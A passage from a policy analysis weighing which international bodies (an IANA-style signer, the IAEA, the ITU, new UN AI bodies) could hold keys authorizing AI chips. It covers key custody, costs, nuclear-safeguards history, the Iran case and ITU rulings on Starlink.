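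An AI chip signer would have a harder time, because Petrie's design fixes the public key permanently in the chip's circuits. This stops anyone from swapping in a different key, but it also limits a new key to chips made later. The signer has to protect the old key for as long as anyone needs the old chips, because destroying it would disable them.

Petrie suggests using different keys for different batches of chips to limit the damage if a key is stolen. If there were a new batch every year and chips stayed in use for five years, a signer would be guarding about five keys at once. Batch keys also conflict with the idea of a global signature, because a signer could refuse to sign for one batch and continue with the rest. If most of that batch had gone to one country, the signer could stop that country's chips.

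Davies has raised the idea of a standby key for the root, stored away from the main one and trusted in advance. Chips could similarly contain a second public key, so that the signer could still authorize them if it lost the main key. If the main key were stolen, however, the chips would keep accepting it unless the signer could make them permanently ignore it.

Advances in codebreaking are a further problem for chips that may run for years after their design is final. Petrie's main design uses elliptic-curve signatures, and a sufficiently powerful quantum computer could work out the private key from the public one. The type of signature is already fixed in a finished chip, whereas the DNS root can switch to another. ICANN's *Proposed Root KSK Algorithm Rollover* (2026) summarizes a public consultation on such a switch, which drew 12 responses ranging from broad support to technical objections.

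Petrie proposes mixing several types of security block on each chip, so that breaking one method would leave the other blocks locked. Some blocks would use quantum-resistant signatures, some would share a secret with the signer, and some would use no cryptography. Sharing secrets makes custody harder. Petrie recommends a different secret for each block, so if a tenth of the blocks in the workload example were of this type, each signer would have to collect 100 million secrets safely from the factory and guard them. The blocks without cryptography become less secure with use, because each licence reveals part of the block's secret. After about five years, an attacker could guess a valid licence with roughly a year of trying.

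### A minimum staff and budget

IANA's procedure requires at least 35 people for two sites. Fourteen are staff. The sites can share two ceremony administrators, two system administrators and two internal witnesses, but each needs its own four safe controllers. The other 21 are outsiders, with seven crypto officers for each site and seven people who hold the backup for both. JPRS uses far fewer people for Japan's .jp domain. Its 2019 ceremony, which created a key for the year, took five employees and two outside witnesses.

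The costs below are estimates based on assumed prices, not published figures. A weekly global signer would cost about $5.5 million a year if it employed the equivalent of 14 full-time staff at $200,000 each, spent $1 million on each of two secure sites, and needed $700,000 for audits, equipment and travel. Most safe controllers work only a few days a year, so a signer that borrowed them from other duties could spend less.

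A per-chip signer would also need people on duty around the clock. Keeping two people at each of the two sites means filling four posts, and each post takes about five employees, so the staff would grow from 14 to 34. With double the spending on sites and $1.2 million for audits and equipment, the total comes to roughly $12 million a year. Neither estimate includes experts to judge when AI has become dangerous enough for a refusal, or officials to examine chip owners' applications.

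Volunteers may be harder to find than money. Four ceremonies a year require 12 attendances by crypto officers, while weekly ceremonies would require 156, or about 11 for each of 14 people. Few would travel across the world that often without pay, which is another reason to sign for a whole quarter at a time.

A candidate with no experience could hire a specialist. Packet Clearing House, for example, manages keys and signs on behalf of domain registries, under the rules in its *DNSSEC Practice Statement* (2024). Hiring such a firm would immediately give an international body access to years of practical experience. But if two signers hired the same contractor, a single mistake or break-in there could affect both signers' keys.

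## The International Atomic Energy Agency and an AI agency modelled on it

A signer can hire a contractor to guard its key, but it must decide for itself when to refuse authorization. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in Vienna has made comparable decisions for decades. States founded it in 1957 to promote nuclear energy and to check that nobody diverts nuclear material to weapons. The IAEA has no expertise in chips, so most proposals for AI would create a similar new agency. The IAEA's record is useful mainly as evidence of how such an agency behaves when a state cheats or a powerful member pressures it.

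### From a declaration to a vote

A state first declares its nuclear material and the design of its plants. Inspectors then visit to count and weigh the material, take samples for laboratory analysis, and leave cameras and seals in place between visits. The agency's staff in Vienna, the secretariat, compare the results with the declaration and draw a conclusion about each state every year. If the figures are inconsistent or the state blocks access, the director general tells the 35-member Board of Governors.

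Only the Board can find a state in non-compliance. It then calls on the state to correct the violation and reports the matter to the UN Security Council. Most Board decisions need a simple majority of the members voting, abstentions don't count, and no member has a veto. The Board can cut off the agency's technical help, but it cannot fine anyone or close a plant. The Security Council decides on sanctions, and five of its members can veto them.

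The agency also defines how much missing nuclear material should worry inspectors. This "significant quantity" is roughly the amount that might be enough to make a nuclear explosive, and the agency sets a goal for how soon inspectors should notice that such an amount is missing.

| Material | Significant quantity | Detection goal |
|---|---|---|
| Separated plutonium | 8 kg | 1 month |
| Highly enriched uranium | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 1 month |
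| Plutonium in spent fuel | 8 kg | 3 months |
| Low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 1 year |

The IAEA's detection goals follow from physics and engineering. According to *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, they roughly match the time a state would need to turn nuclear material into weapon parts if it had already built the facilities and rehearsed the process.

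The quantities depend partly on the cost of inspections. Moore (2025) points out in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"* that the US Department of Energy uses 4 kg for plutonium, half the agency's figure. If the agency adopted the lower number, it would have to inspect about twice as often, and the member states would have to pay for the extra inspections. The uranium figures have not changed since 1980.

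The IAEA's secretariat asked for a budget increase to match inflation, but members froze the budget in cash terms. *The Agency's Programme and Budget 2026–2027*, published in 2025, gives verification €171.4 million for 2026, or 39% of the operating budget. In 2024 the IAEA carried out more than 3,000 field checks at over 1,300 sites in 190 states, with only a few hundred inspectors. That is a little over two visits per site per year, at very roughly €130,000 per site. Guarding an authorization key and signing with it would cost an estimated $5.5–12 million a year, which is cheap compared with verification, so an AI agency would spend most of its money on finding out what chip owners were doing.

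### Failures to detect and failures to act

The agency's clearest detection failure was in Iraq. Inspectors regularly visited the declared reactors at Tuwaitha while Iraqi engineers worked on enriching uranium in other buildings there and at other sites. The agency learned the extent of the programme only after Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991 and the ceasefire terms let inspectors go almost anywhere. Until then, they had mostly checked what Iraq chose to declare. The agency later began testing dust samples for traces of undeclared work, and in 1997 its Board approved the Additional Protocol, an optional agreement that gives inspectors wider access.

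A secret data centre would pose the same problem for an AI agency, though a smaller one if every chip needed its own licence, because hidden chips would stop working when their licences expired. Inspectors would still have to find chips that were made without the lock or whose owners had broken it.

In North Korea the inspectors detected a false declaration. The government declared in 1992 that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium in a single operation, but the inspectors' samples showed that it had done so more than once. In February 1993 the agency demanded access to two suspected waste sites. North Korea refused and announced that it would leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Within weeks the Board found North Korea in non-compliance, and the Security Council asked the country to reconsider its withdrawal. Ten years later North Korea expelled the inspectors and the Board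 referred the case again. The Council imposed no sanctions until 2006, the year of North Korea's first nuclear test.

| Case | How the problem came to light | Board vote (for–against–abstaining) | Security Council |
|---|---|---|---|
| North Korea, April 1993 | Agency's samples | 28–2–4 | Appeal, no sanctions |
| North Korea, February 2003 | Expulsion of inspectors | 31–0–2 | No sanctions until 2006 |
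| Iran, September 2005 and February 2006 | Exile group, then inspectors | 22–1–12, then 27–3–5 | Sanctions from December 2006 |
| Iran, June 2025 and September 2026 | Agency's investigation | 19–3–11, then 23–3–8 | Action unlikely |

Chatham House's *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI* (2023) described the IAEA as extraordinarily successful, except in Iraq in the late 1980s. It also credited the agency with helping to reverse violations everywhere except North Korea, "including thus far in Iran". Events since June 2025 have made the claim about Iran out of date.

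### Iran since June 2025

On 12 June 2025 the Board found Iran in non-compliance because Iran had failed since 2019 to cooperate fully over nuclear material at undeclared sites. The IAEA had concluded that three of these sites belonged to a secret, structured nuclear programme that ran until the early 2000s. The formal finding therefore came more than twenty years after much of that work, which is slow even allowing for Iran's obstruction.

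Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites the next day, the United States joined in, and Iran suspended cooperation with the IAEA. In a letter of 30 July, the IAEA reminded Iran of the one-month goal for highly enriched uranium and said a check was overdue (IAEA 2025). By November, inspectors were back at many of the undamaged sites, but Iran kept them out of the bombed ones (IAEA 2025).

The agency then stopped all its field work in Iran in February 2026 because of a new military conflict. In June the IAEA (2026) reported that it had resumed field work with one inspection, at the Bushehr power plant, and that for a year it had been unable to verify 440 kg of highly enriched uranium. If all of that is enriched to 60%, the highest level Iran had declared, it contains about 264 kg of uranium-235, more than ten significant quantities.

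In a resolution of 10 June, *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), the IAEA's Board expressed regret that Iran had remedied nothing in a year and threatened to report it to the Security Council. The Board voted to do so on 9 September, nearly 15 months after its original finding. Russia and China voted against, and the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) describes action in the Council as unlikely because both countries have a veto there.

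Iran told the agency in November that talks on monitoring could not proceed under military threat (Associated Press, *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed*, 2026). The uranium was still unaccounted for when the director general told the Board on 19 November that inspectors had visited only Bushehr in the previous quarter (Murphy, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*, 2026).

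If the missing stock had been AI chips on per-chip licences, and the agency signed only for chips it could verify, Iran's chips would have stopped within weeks of the summer of 2025, without a vote. The IAEA has never had such a strong instrument. But in February 2026, fighting kept the inspectors away. Under the same rule, a country could lose the use of its data centres because somebody else bombed it, and an attacker could cause the shutdown on purpose. A licensing agency would need a separate rule for sites that inspectors cannot reach through no fault of the owner.

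The voting rule would matter as much. Even the September 2026 resolution got only 23 votes from the Board's 35 members, which was enough because it needed only a simple majority. A two-thirds rule would have required 24. If an AI agency needed 24 votes to refuse a licence, the same majority would be too small, and if it needed 24 to issue one, any 12 members could switch off a country's chips by abstaining.

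### Contradicting the largest funder

The best evidence of the agency's independence comes from Iraq in 2003. The United States, which pays about a quarter of the regular budget, argued that Iraq had revived its nuclear weapons programme. On 7 March Mohamed ElBaradei, then director general, told the Security Council that inspectors had found no evidence of this. He also said that documents about Iraqi purchases of uranium from Niger were not authentic, and that aluminium tubes Iraq had tried to buy were probably not for enriching uranium. The invasion began within two weeks. American investigators later found no revived programme either.

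The United States, the agency's main funder, opposed a third term for ElBaradei, who had contradicted it on a question of war and been right. The Board reappointed him anyway in 2005. His findings did not stop the war, but he had only the power to report them. An official who could have withheld a required signature would have been a more tempting target for removal.

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which checks compliance with the treaty banning those weapons, fared worse. Its members unanimously re-elected its first director-general, the Brazilian diplomat José Bustani, in 2000. In early 2002 the United States accused him of mismanagement and campaigned for his removal. Bustani had been trying to persuade Iraq to join the treaty and admit OPCW inspectors, and he believed the United States wanted to remove him because inspections would have hindered a war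 with Iraq. On 22 April a special conference of the member states dismissed him by 48 votes to 7, with 43 abstentions.

Bustani took the case to the Administrative Tribunal of the International Labour Organization, which hears employment disputes at the OPCW. In July 2003 the tribunal ruled the dismissal unlawful and awarded him his pay for the rest of his term plus €50,000 in damages. By then his successor had been in office for about a year, and Bustani did not get the post back.

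That is a bad precedent for a signer. Buterin's pause would last one or two years, and the campaign against Bustani took a few months. Any government that wanted its chips back would have time to replace the head of the agency and get the new one to sign. It's hard to tell from two cases which outcome is typical. Opponents had to win over a majority in both cases, but 43 abstentions made this easier in Bustani's, because the two-thirds requirement counted only votes cast.

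### The uranium bank in Kazakhstan

The IAEA does control one physical resource that it can release or withhold. In December 2010 the Board approved a reserve of low-enriched uranium, which fuels ordinary power reactors, for countries whose suppliers fail to deliver. Donors gave about $150 million, a third of it from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit. Kazakhstan hosts the reserve at a metallurgical plant in Oskemen, where the uranium arrived in late 2019. The site can hold 90 tonnes, about enough to fill one large reactor.

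A member state can buy from the bank if it meets these conditions:

- its supply has broken down, and it cannot get fuel on the market, from another state or in any other way;
- the agency has concluded that the state has not diverted declared material, and the Board has no open question about its safeguards;
- the state has an agreement that puts all its peaceful nuclear activities under inspection.

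The director general decides whether a request qualifies, and the buyer pays in advance. The Board doesn't have to vote on each sale, because it has already approved the conditions and a model contract.

An AI agency could copy this division of labour. The Board meets roughly once a quarter, too rarely to sign authorizations every week, let alone license individual chips. But its members could agree on the criteria when there is no crisis and leave the director general to apply them. The Board would keep some influence over individual cases, as it does with the bank, which cannot sell to a state under investigation.

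The fuel bank has almost no record to learn from. No state drew on it in its first five years, so no director general had to refuse a request. A refusal would also do less harm than a missing chip licence, since a reactor can run on the fuel it already has until the next refuelling, often a year or more away. A licence is easier to deliver than uranium because it is a short message that can travel by any route. Uranium leaving Kazakhstan has to cross Russia or China, and the agency needed transit agreements with both.

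The vote to create the bank was 28 to 0, but six members abstained, among them Brazil, Argentina and South Africa. Some developing countries feared that rich states would use a guaranteed supply as an argument against letting others enrich uranium themselves. Countries that depend on foreign AI chips would probably have a similar worry about an agency that could switch those chips off.

### Proposals for an "IAEA for AI"

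Academics, companies and political leaders began calling for an AI agency modelled on the IAEA in 2023, but most didn't say what it would do. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) gives much of the missing detail. It proposes an International AI Agency that would set safety standards for the most advanced models, monitor whether companies and states followed them, and share the benefits of AI with its members. The agency would grow out of the national AI safety institutes, first through joint testing and common standards and later through remote monitoring and trial inspections of data centres.

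States would have an incentive to join because, under a companion treaty called the Secure Chips Agreement, only those that complied with the agency's standards could import the most advanced AI chips. Belfield's proposal therefore controls chips mainly when they are imported. A state that imported its chips and then broke the rules would keep them, whereas with an authorization key, the keyholder could stop them from working by withholding authorization. Belfield does mention on-chip features as a later phase of the agreement, but would have the agency carry out inspections rather than issue licences.

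Belfield contrasts the agency with an International AI Organization, proposed by Trager and others in 2023, that would certify whole countries, much as the International Civil Aviation Organization does. If licences depended on that certificate, a country that lost it would lose all its licences at once. An agency that monitored individual companies could stop one data centre without affecting the others.

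Al Ramiah and colleagues want an oversight body, possibly modelled on the IAEA or the OPCW, to inspect the firms that make chips and chipmaking tools. They separate writing rules, enforcing them and checking compliance, and they place licensing under enforcement.

The idea gained prominent backers in 2026. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, called for an IAEA-style body at a summit in New Delhi (Kalak, 2026, *Sam Altman calls for “IAEA for AI” at global summit*). In May, The Express Tribune's *OpenAI floats idea of global AI watchdog* (2026) reported that OpenAI supported a global body led by the United States, with China as a member. *We can’t wait for an AI crisis before taking action*, from the National University of Singapore, calls for a blueprint for an agency that would also spread the benefits of AI more fairly. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec,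 2026) assesses whether each of 24 IAEA verification tools could work for AI.

A body led by the United States would struggle to pass the test of independence, whatever China's status in it. Copying the IAEA too closely would cause a different problem, because the five states that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognizes as nuclear powers accept inspections only voluntarily. Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024* reports that the agency vouches only for material at selected facilities in those countries, and that they may withdraw material from inspection. These terms were needed to get them to sign. An AI agency that exempted the leading powers in the same way would inspect every country except the United States and China.

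*Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) starts with those two countries instead. They would have to declare every training run above a certain size, and a jointly governed technical secretariat would compare records from the chips with inventories and ask for access if something looked wrong. The arrangement is meant to warn each side of what the other is doing, without capping what either may build. Daley concedes that a country expecting a lasting advantage from its lead would have little reason to join. The secretariat could hold a key, but its independence would be limited if both governments had to approve each decision, because either could block it.

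### Private chips and trade secrets

Nuclear inspectors look for a few materials with few uses, mostly in plants that governments own or closely regulate. AI chips belong to private companies, and the same chip can serve a hospital and train a dangerous model on the same day. Critics add that AI is software, which people can copy and send anywhere.

Belfield replies that a trained model may be intangible, but training one takes enormous amounts of hardware and electricity. An agency could concentrate on the five to ten largest companies. The supply chain is also narrower than the nuclear one, with one to three firms at many steps, compared with 6 to 59 manufacturers for each kind of nuclear dual-use equipment. Belfield acknowledges that this argument depends on training staying concentrated. Al Ramiah and colleagues cite Google DeepMind research in which training spread over distant machines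 needed about a hundredth of the usual communication capacity. Scattered chips are harder to inspect, but withholding a licence would stop them just as well as it would stop chips in a single building.

Secrecy is the harder problem. Giving a rival enough access to reassure it would also reveal secrets worth stealing. Daley recalls that in 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year under a nuclear test ban, while the United States wanted seven. The treaty they signed that year did not cover underground tests, which were the ones that needed inspections.

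Remote checks may ease this. Belfield describes a scheme in which an auditor sends challenges to randomly chosen chips and learns from the response time whether a chip is busy, but not what it is computing. AMC Insights (2026), a review of past inspection regimes, found that international institutions used remote monitoring eight to nine times as often as states inspecting each other directly. It recommends continuous monitoring of computing power, with site visits as a backup. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* goes further and proposes posting inspectors alongside data-centre staff, where they could question employees and examine the hardware. The inspectors would make a training run much harder to hide, but they would also see a great deal that the company and its government would prefer to keep private.

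### Whether an agency could keep up

The IAEA can still use uranium figures from 1980 because the physics of a bomb doesn't change. An AI agency would have to keep revising its limits, since better algorithms let developers do more with the same number of calculations. Nobody knows the AI equivalent of a conversion time, which is how long it would take to get from a permitted model to a dangerous one.

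Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest that an expert panel regularly adjust the limit on training runs, lowering it when a model matches earlier performance with less computation. The regulator could then change the limit without renegotiating a treaty. Moore's account of the plutonium figure suggests that even a technical number becomes political once it determines how much inspection members must pay for. The AI limit would also determine whose chips stopped, so the panel would face greater political pressure.

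Belfield responds to the worry about speed by pointing out that the IAEA also started small. Its first rules covered only research reactors and small power reactors, and expanded over decades. Belfield also expected a new generation of models only every year or two, which would give inspectors time between rounds. That expectation no longer holds, because leading companies now release important models several times a year. A signer that only had to decide on a general pause would cope better with this pace than one that had to approve each model.

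### Inspecting is different from licensing

In *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an “IAEA for AI”* (June 2025), Brundage wrote that an agency able to locate and inspect the biggest data centres would not be enough to prevent an international crisis over AI. The case of Iran supports this, because the IAEA raised the alarm but what followed depended on governments and their air forces.

Giving the inspectors a key would let them act on their own findings, but it would also put their work under more political pressure. At present, an inspector's report is one step in a long process, and several political bodies can stop it from having any consequences. If the report decided whether a country's data centres ran next week, governments would fight over the choice of inspectors, the samples and the wording. Much less was at stake in the September 2026 referral, which had little prospect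 of leading to sanctions, but Russia, China and Iran still condemned it for politicizing what should be "a technical matter".

Inspection and authorization could be kept separate, as they are in the nuclear industry, where the IAEA inspects reactors but national regulators license them. An AI inspectorate could publish its findings and leave one or more separate signers to act on them. If a government then removed a signer whose decisions it disliked, it would still have to answer the inspectors' published report. But this arrangement works only if the signers take the reports seriously. If they need a political vote before refusing authorization, the scheme will have the same weakness as the UN Security Council.

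Belfield wants the AI agency to have the same dual mandate as the IAEA, promoting the technology as well as policing it, and says that it "would not seek to prevent frontier AI development". Promotion would give countries a reason to join. Technical help is much of what the IAEA offers its 180 members, and few poor countries would join an agency that only restricted them. If it had to sign chip authorizations, though, an agency with a mission to spread AI would find it awkward to halt all AI, and would probably err towards letting a needed pause fail.

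Nuclear inspectors' experience is more relevant to per-chip licences than to a global signature. Inspectors check whether a particular state has kept its promises, and a per-chip signer would check much the same about a chip's owner. A global signer would have to judge whether AI development as a whole had become too dangerous to continue, even if every company had obeyed the rules, and the IAEA's Board has never had to decide whether all the world's reactors should shut down.

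## The International Telecommunication Union

The International Telecommunication Union (ITU) in Geneva coordinates the world's radio frequencies and satellite orbits. It has no inspectors, but since 2023 it has been asking foreign governments to have satellite internet terminals in Iran switched off. This is closer to the work of signing chip authorizations than most of what the IAEA does. After three years, the requests had achieved nothing.

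The ITU is a plausible candidate, mainly because almost every government already belongs to it and is used to its technical rules. But none of Buterin, Petrie, or Al Ramiah and colleagues names it as a signer.

### Members, money and elected officials

European states founded the union in 1865 to coordinate telegraph traffic, and it later became a UN agency. Its 194 members are the UN's 193 member states and the Vatican. Taiwan, whose factories make most of the world's advanced AI chips, is not a member.

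| Organ | Who sits on it | How often it meets |
|---|---|---|
| Plenipotentiary Conference | All member states | Every 4 years |
| World Radiocommunication Conference | All member states | Every 3 or 4 years |
| Council | 48 elected states | Once a year |
| Radio Regulations Board | 12 elected individuals | About 3 times a year |
| Secretary-General, deputy and three directors | 5 elected officials | Full time |

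The Plenipotentiary Conference sets policy and elects the Council, the Board and the five officials. The World Radiocommunication Conference revises the Radio Regulations, a binding treaty on the use of frequencies and orbits. Between conferences, the Council controls the budget, and the Board interprets the treaty and settles disputes (Alexander 2026, *ITU Shatters Glass Ceiling*).

Each government chooses how many units of 318,000 Swiss francs to pay the ITU each year. The United States has usually chosen 30, or about 9.5 million francs. That is less than a tenth of the ITU's budget, whereas the United States pays about a quarter of the IAEA's, so the ITU could more easily survive if the United States withheld money to punish it.

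About 900 companies, technical groups and universities also belong to the ITU. They pay fees and help to write standards, but they cannot vote in elections or on treaties. A chipmaker could therefore help to draft the technical rules for its own products.

### How an order to sign or refuse could arise

The union's constitution covers telecommunications, so its members would probably have to amend it before the union could license computing chips. An amendment needs votes from two-thirds of the delegations entitled to vote at a Plenipotentiary Conference, or 120 votes if all 179 states at the last conference had that right. The next conference is due in 2030.

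With a mandate in place, the Secretary-General could sign every week unless another organ ordered a refusal. The Council meets too rarely to give that order in a crisis. This year's session ran from 28 April to 8 May (ITU, 2026). If a danger appeared in June, the Council could not order a refusal until the following spring unless it held a special session.

A board of experts like the Radio Regulations Board would be a better choice. Its members serve as individuals, and the constitution forbids them to take instructions from their governments or to intervene in decisions that directly concern their own country. Without unanimity, a decision needs eight of the 12 votes, so any five members could block it. That would keep the chips running if the board had to vote to refuse an authorization, or stop them if it had to vote to sign one.

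The ban on board members judging their own country works for a dispute between two states, and it would work for per-chip licences. But a global signature affects every country with AI chips, so the ban would disqualify nearly the whole board.

A government that loses before the Board can appeal to the next World Radiocommunication Conference, which may be years away. That would be too late to help a company whose chips had stopped or to undo a wrongly granted licence.

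### Registers and certificates

Most of the union's daily technical work is record-keeping. A government that wants to register a satellite network sends in the planned frequencies and orbits. The union's staff check them against the treaty and publish them so that other governments can object to likely interference. Once the governments have settled any conflicts, the staff enter the network in a master register. The entry entitles the network to protection from interference by later networks, but deleting the entry does not switch off any satellites.

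Companies cannot file with the ITU themselves and must find a government to do it. The American company SpaceX, for example, went through Norway for the Starlink filings at issue in Iran. If the ITU handled chip licences the same way, an AI company that expected trouble from one government could look for a friendlier one to apply for it.

The union also published X.509, the format for the certificates that websites use to prove their identity. It appeared in 1988 as part of a standard for electronic directories, which the union developed with the standards body ISO. An X.509 certificate contains a public key, its owner's name, a serial number and the dates it is valid, all signed by the issuer. A chip licence would need similar fields, so the people who maintain X.509 already understand much of what a licence would have to contain.

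The union wrote the X.509 certificate standard, but other organizations issue the certificates, and browser makers decide which issuers to trust. Writing the standard is therefore weak evidence that the union could guard a key for decades and sign on time every week. IANA's key ceremonies are much better evidence that IANA could.

### The Dubai treaty of 2012

In December 2012 the members met in Dubai to revise the International Telecommunication Regulations, a 1988 treaty on how telephone networks exchange and bill for international traffic. Russia, China and several Arab states wanted the union to have a larger role in the internet, while the United States and its allies wanted to keep the internet out of the treaty. The final text included articles on network security and unsolicited bulk messages, which the American side feared governments would use to justify controls on content.

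The conference broke down over a sentence recognizing member states' right of access to international telecommunication services. The sentence appealed to countries that had lost services because of sanctions. Iran called for a vote, which the supporters won by 77 to 33 with 8 abstentions, and the United States then announced that it would not sign the treaty. Eighty-nine states signed, including Russia, China and most African and Arab states. The 55 that did not sign included the United States, Japan, India and most of Europe.

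The split did little practical harm because states that rejected the new treaty could stay under the old one. A global signature authorizing AI chips would not allow that. Only 62% of the 144 states entitled to sign the treaty did so. A similar split over AI would fall short of the two-thirds needed to amend the union's constitution, so the union would probably not get an authorization key.

The union's members have quarreled over access to telephone and internet services, which many governments wanted guaranteed as a right. If the union held an authorization key, those governments would probably want the same right to computing power and be reluctant to let the union refuse to authorize chips.

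### Chinese proposals on internet protocols and facial recognition

In 2019 the Chinese company Huawei, backed by state telecoms operators and the industry ministry, asked the union to start work on "New IP", a redesign of the protocol that carries data across the internet. Huawei argued that future uses such as holographic calls would need the redesign. Critics feared it would give network operators, and the states behind them, a built-in way to cut users off. They also objected that other engineering bodies already maintained the existing protocol. The union did not adopt the plan.

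Chinese firms including ZTE and Dahua proposed ITU standards for facial recognition and video surveillance. Such standards are voluntary, but poorer countries that lack the staff to write their own often adopt them as policy. Human rights groups complained that companies were writing rules for their own surveillance products in committees that few outsiders attended.

Any member may make proposals, so these cases are not evidence of misconduct by the union. But they suggest where a company or government might try to influence a signer. Either could send enough engineers to sway the committee that defines which chips need a licence, or how a chip measures its work, without trying to influence the vote on a pause.

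A Chinese official, Zhao Houlin, led the union at the time and said publicly that nobody had produced proof of American security claims against Huawei. Washington would hardly have trusted him with an authorization key. His successor, Doreen Bogdan-Martin, is an American who beat a Russian candidate by 139 votes to 25, according to ITU (2022), and China could now be just as reluctant to trust her with one.

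### Three years of rulings on Starlink in Iran

Iran has not licensed Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service, but people smuggle the terminals in, partly to get around censorship. Iran complained to the ITU, whose Radio Regulations require a transmitter to have permission from the government of the territory where it operates.

The Radio Regulations Board took up the case in March 2023. De Selding's *US, Norway duck issue of illicit Starlink use in Iran* reports that Norway and the United States replied that SpaceX had not authorized the use and that Iran's own government might be the user. His *International regulators ask US, Norway to ‘immediately disable’ Starlink service in Iran* reports that on 27 October the Board asked both countries to have the terminals disabled immediately. An institution that signed chip authorizations every week would have had to make about 30 decisions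 in the seven months before that request.

According to ITU's case record, *Provision of Starlink satellite services*, the Board then ruled that SpaceX could not satisfy the rules just by forbidding unauthorized use in its customer contracts, and that the company had to act even if Iran had not first found each terminal. In 2025 the Board added that an operator able to locate and disable unauthorized terminals had to do so. The treaty resolution does not state this explicitly, but the Board called it an "implied requirement", based on what governments had intended when they adopted the text.

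Norway answered that it would not force the operator to comply without an explicit rule. The United States said in November 2025 that it had met all its obligations and supported the free flow of information, according to ASL19's *Countering Misinformation* (2026).

Starlink could disable terminals remotely. The Board noted that it had recently cut off more than 2,500 that were operating illegally in another area. Altagrove's *It took Uganda just 24 hours to switch off illegal Starlink terminals* contrasts Iran's long wait with the company's quick response in Uganda. SpaceX was seeking a licence there, which gave it a commercial reason to please the government that it did not have in Iran.

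The Board applied pressure mainly through publicity, and it put the case on a public web page despite objections from Norway and the United States. In March 2026 it found that Norway had broken the rules, but concluded that it had no authority to suspend the satellites' frequency assignments as punishment. Norway had not replied to the latest complaint, and the United States said that the Board was exceeding its mandate. The Board recorded that three years had passed "without any progress" and decided to report the difficulties to the 2027 World Radiocommunication Conference. Iran filed another submission in June, as ITU's *Submission by the Administration of the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2026) shows.

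The Board's repeated rulings against the United States, which designs most of the world's AI chips, are good evidence of its independence, especially since an American led the union at the time. The Board also read its own powers narrowly, which should reassure governments that fear a signer might invent new grounds for stopping chips.

The case is poor evidence that governments would obey. De Selding's *On Starlink in Iran & Russia jamming of European satellites* treats it as a reason to doubt that the union could regulate space debris. If the union held an authorization key, it would not need help from Norway or SpaceX. But, as with the head of the IAEA, the power to stop chips would give the United States a stronger reason to replace the Board's members or leave the union.

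The principle the Board applied would also be dangerous in a per-chip scheme. If a chip could run only with the consent of the host country's government, every government could shut down computing it disliked, including a newspaper's or an opposition party's.

### What the 2026 conference in Doha decided

The latest Plenipotentiary Conference ended in Doha on 27 November 2026. CircleID's *ITU Sets Four-Year Priorities for Network Resilience, Connectivity and AI Standards* reports that 158 of the 179 states that attended signed the Final Acts. On AI, the members agreed to promote secure and interoperable use, support international standards, and help developing countries build skills (Gibson, 2026, *Governments strengthen global cooperation on digital technologies*). None of the priorities Gibson lists would give the union power over chips or AI developers.

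The union's existing AI work has the same emphasis. In July its AI for Good summit and a companion forum drew over 12,000 participants from 177 countries (ITU, *AI for Good and WSIS Forum 2026 close with global push*, 2026). Conferences and standards give it useful contacts, but they don't equip it to judge when a model has become too dangerous. The UN has assigned scientific assessment of AI to a separate panel, and an ITU signer would have to take advice from that panel or another outside body. The signer would probably be as reluctant to order a pause as an agency with the IAEA's dual mandate.

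The members' old disagreement about the internet also continued. Before the conference, some governments proposed renegotiating the treaty that had divided the members in Dubai. Alexander, who managed the end of US oversight of ICANN as an American official, thinks open conflicts over the internet are fading. CircleID is more cautious because the union's closing announcement does not explain how the members resolved these proposals.

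Bogdan-Martin ran unopposed for a second term and won 164 of 173 votes, according to Pham's *ITU re-elects Doreen Bogdan-Martin for second term as secretary-general*. The other four top posts went to candidates from Bahrain, Japan, France and Estonia. Estonia's Nele Leosk defeated the incumbent from Zimbabwe, leaving Africa without a top post. China also has no top post, but both it and the United States won seats on the Council and the Radio Regulations Board.

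Russia did not win a seat on the ITU Council or the Radio Regulations Board. Its candidate for the Board received 58 votes, against 111 for Azerbaijan's and 70 for Kazakhstan's, according to Reuters' *Russia Loses UN Telecoms Agency Leadership Vote* (2026). Ukraine's ambassador in Geneva said afterwards that Russia would stay isolated until it stopped its aggression. An election that depends on a war is an unreliable way to choose the people who would control every country's chips, even if many people think Russia deserved to lose. A future election could also go differently. Russia received 72 votes for the Council, according to EconoTimes' *Russia Fails to Win ITU Council and Radio Regulations Board Seats* (2026), and diplomats told Farge (2026), in *Russia hopes to reduce its isolation by getting posts at UN*, that governments were becoming less willing to oppose it openly.

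## The UN's new AI bodies and the Security Council

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly, where each of the 193 member states has a vote, set up two bodies for AI. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI assesses research, and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a yearly conference. An institution holding the keys could take advice from both, but neither can give orders. The Security Council can issue orders that bind every member state, but any of the Council's five permanent members can veto them.

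### Forty scientists and a two-day conference

The UN General Assembly's founding resolution, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), gives the panel 40 members, who serve three-year terms in a personal capacity. The Secretary-General recommends a list of candidates after an open call, and the Assembly appoints the members. No more than two may share a nationality or an affiliation, so Americans and Chinese together can fill at most four seats. UN employees cannot join, and candidates must disclose any interests that might bias them. The panel has two co-chairs, one from a developed country and one from a developing country.

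These rules would give a signer good geographic balance and some independence, but the panel has no budget of its own. The Secretary-General has to find staff for it "within existing resources". The resolution also encourages governments, companies and foundations to make voluntary contributions, which must be public, so an AI company could help pay for the panel that assesses its products. Voluntary contributions are also a poor way to fund an institution that has to hold keys for years.

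The panel's main task is to summarize existing research once a year in a "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" report. It can also publish short briefs on single topics. Under these terms, the panel could tell a signer that a danger exists but probably could not advise the signer to refuse to sign.

The resolution limits both bodies to non-military AI. The panel therefore comes closer than most institutions to being the non-military signer that Buterin requires, but it has no mandate to study military systems, which worry him most.

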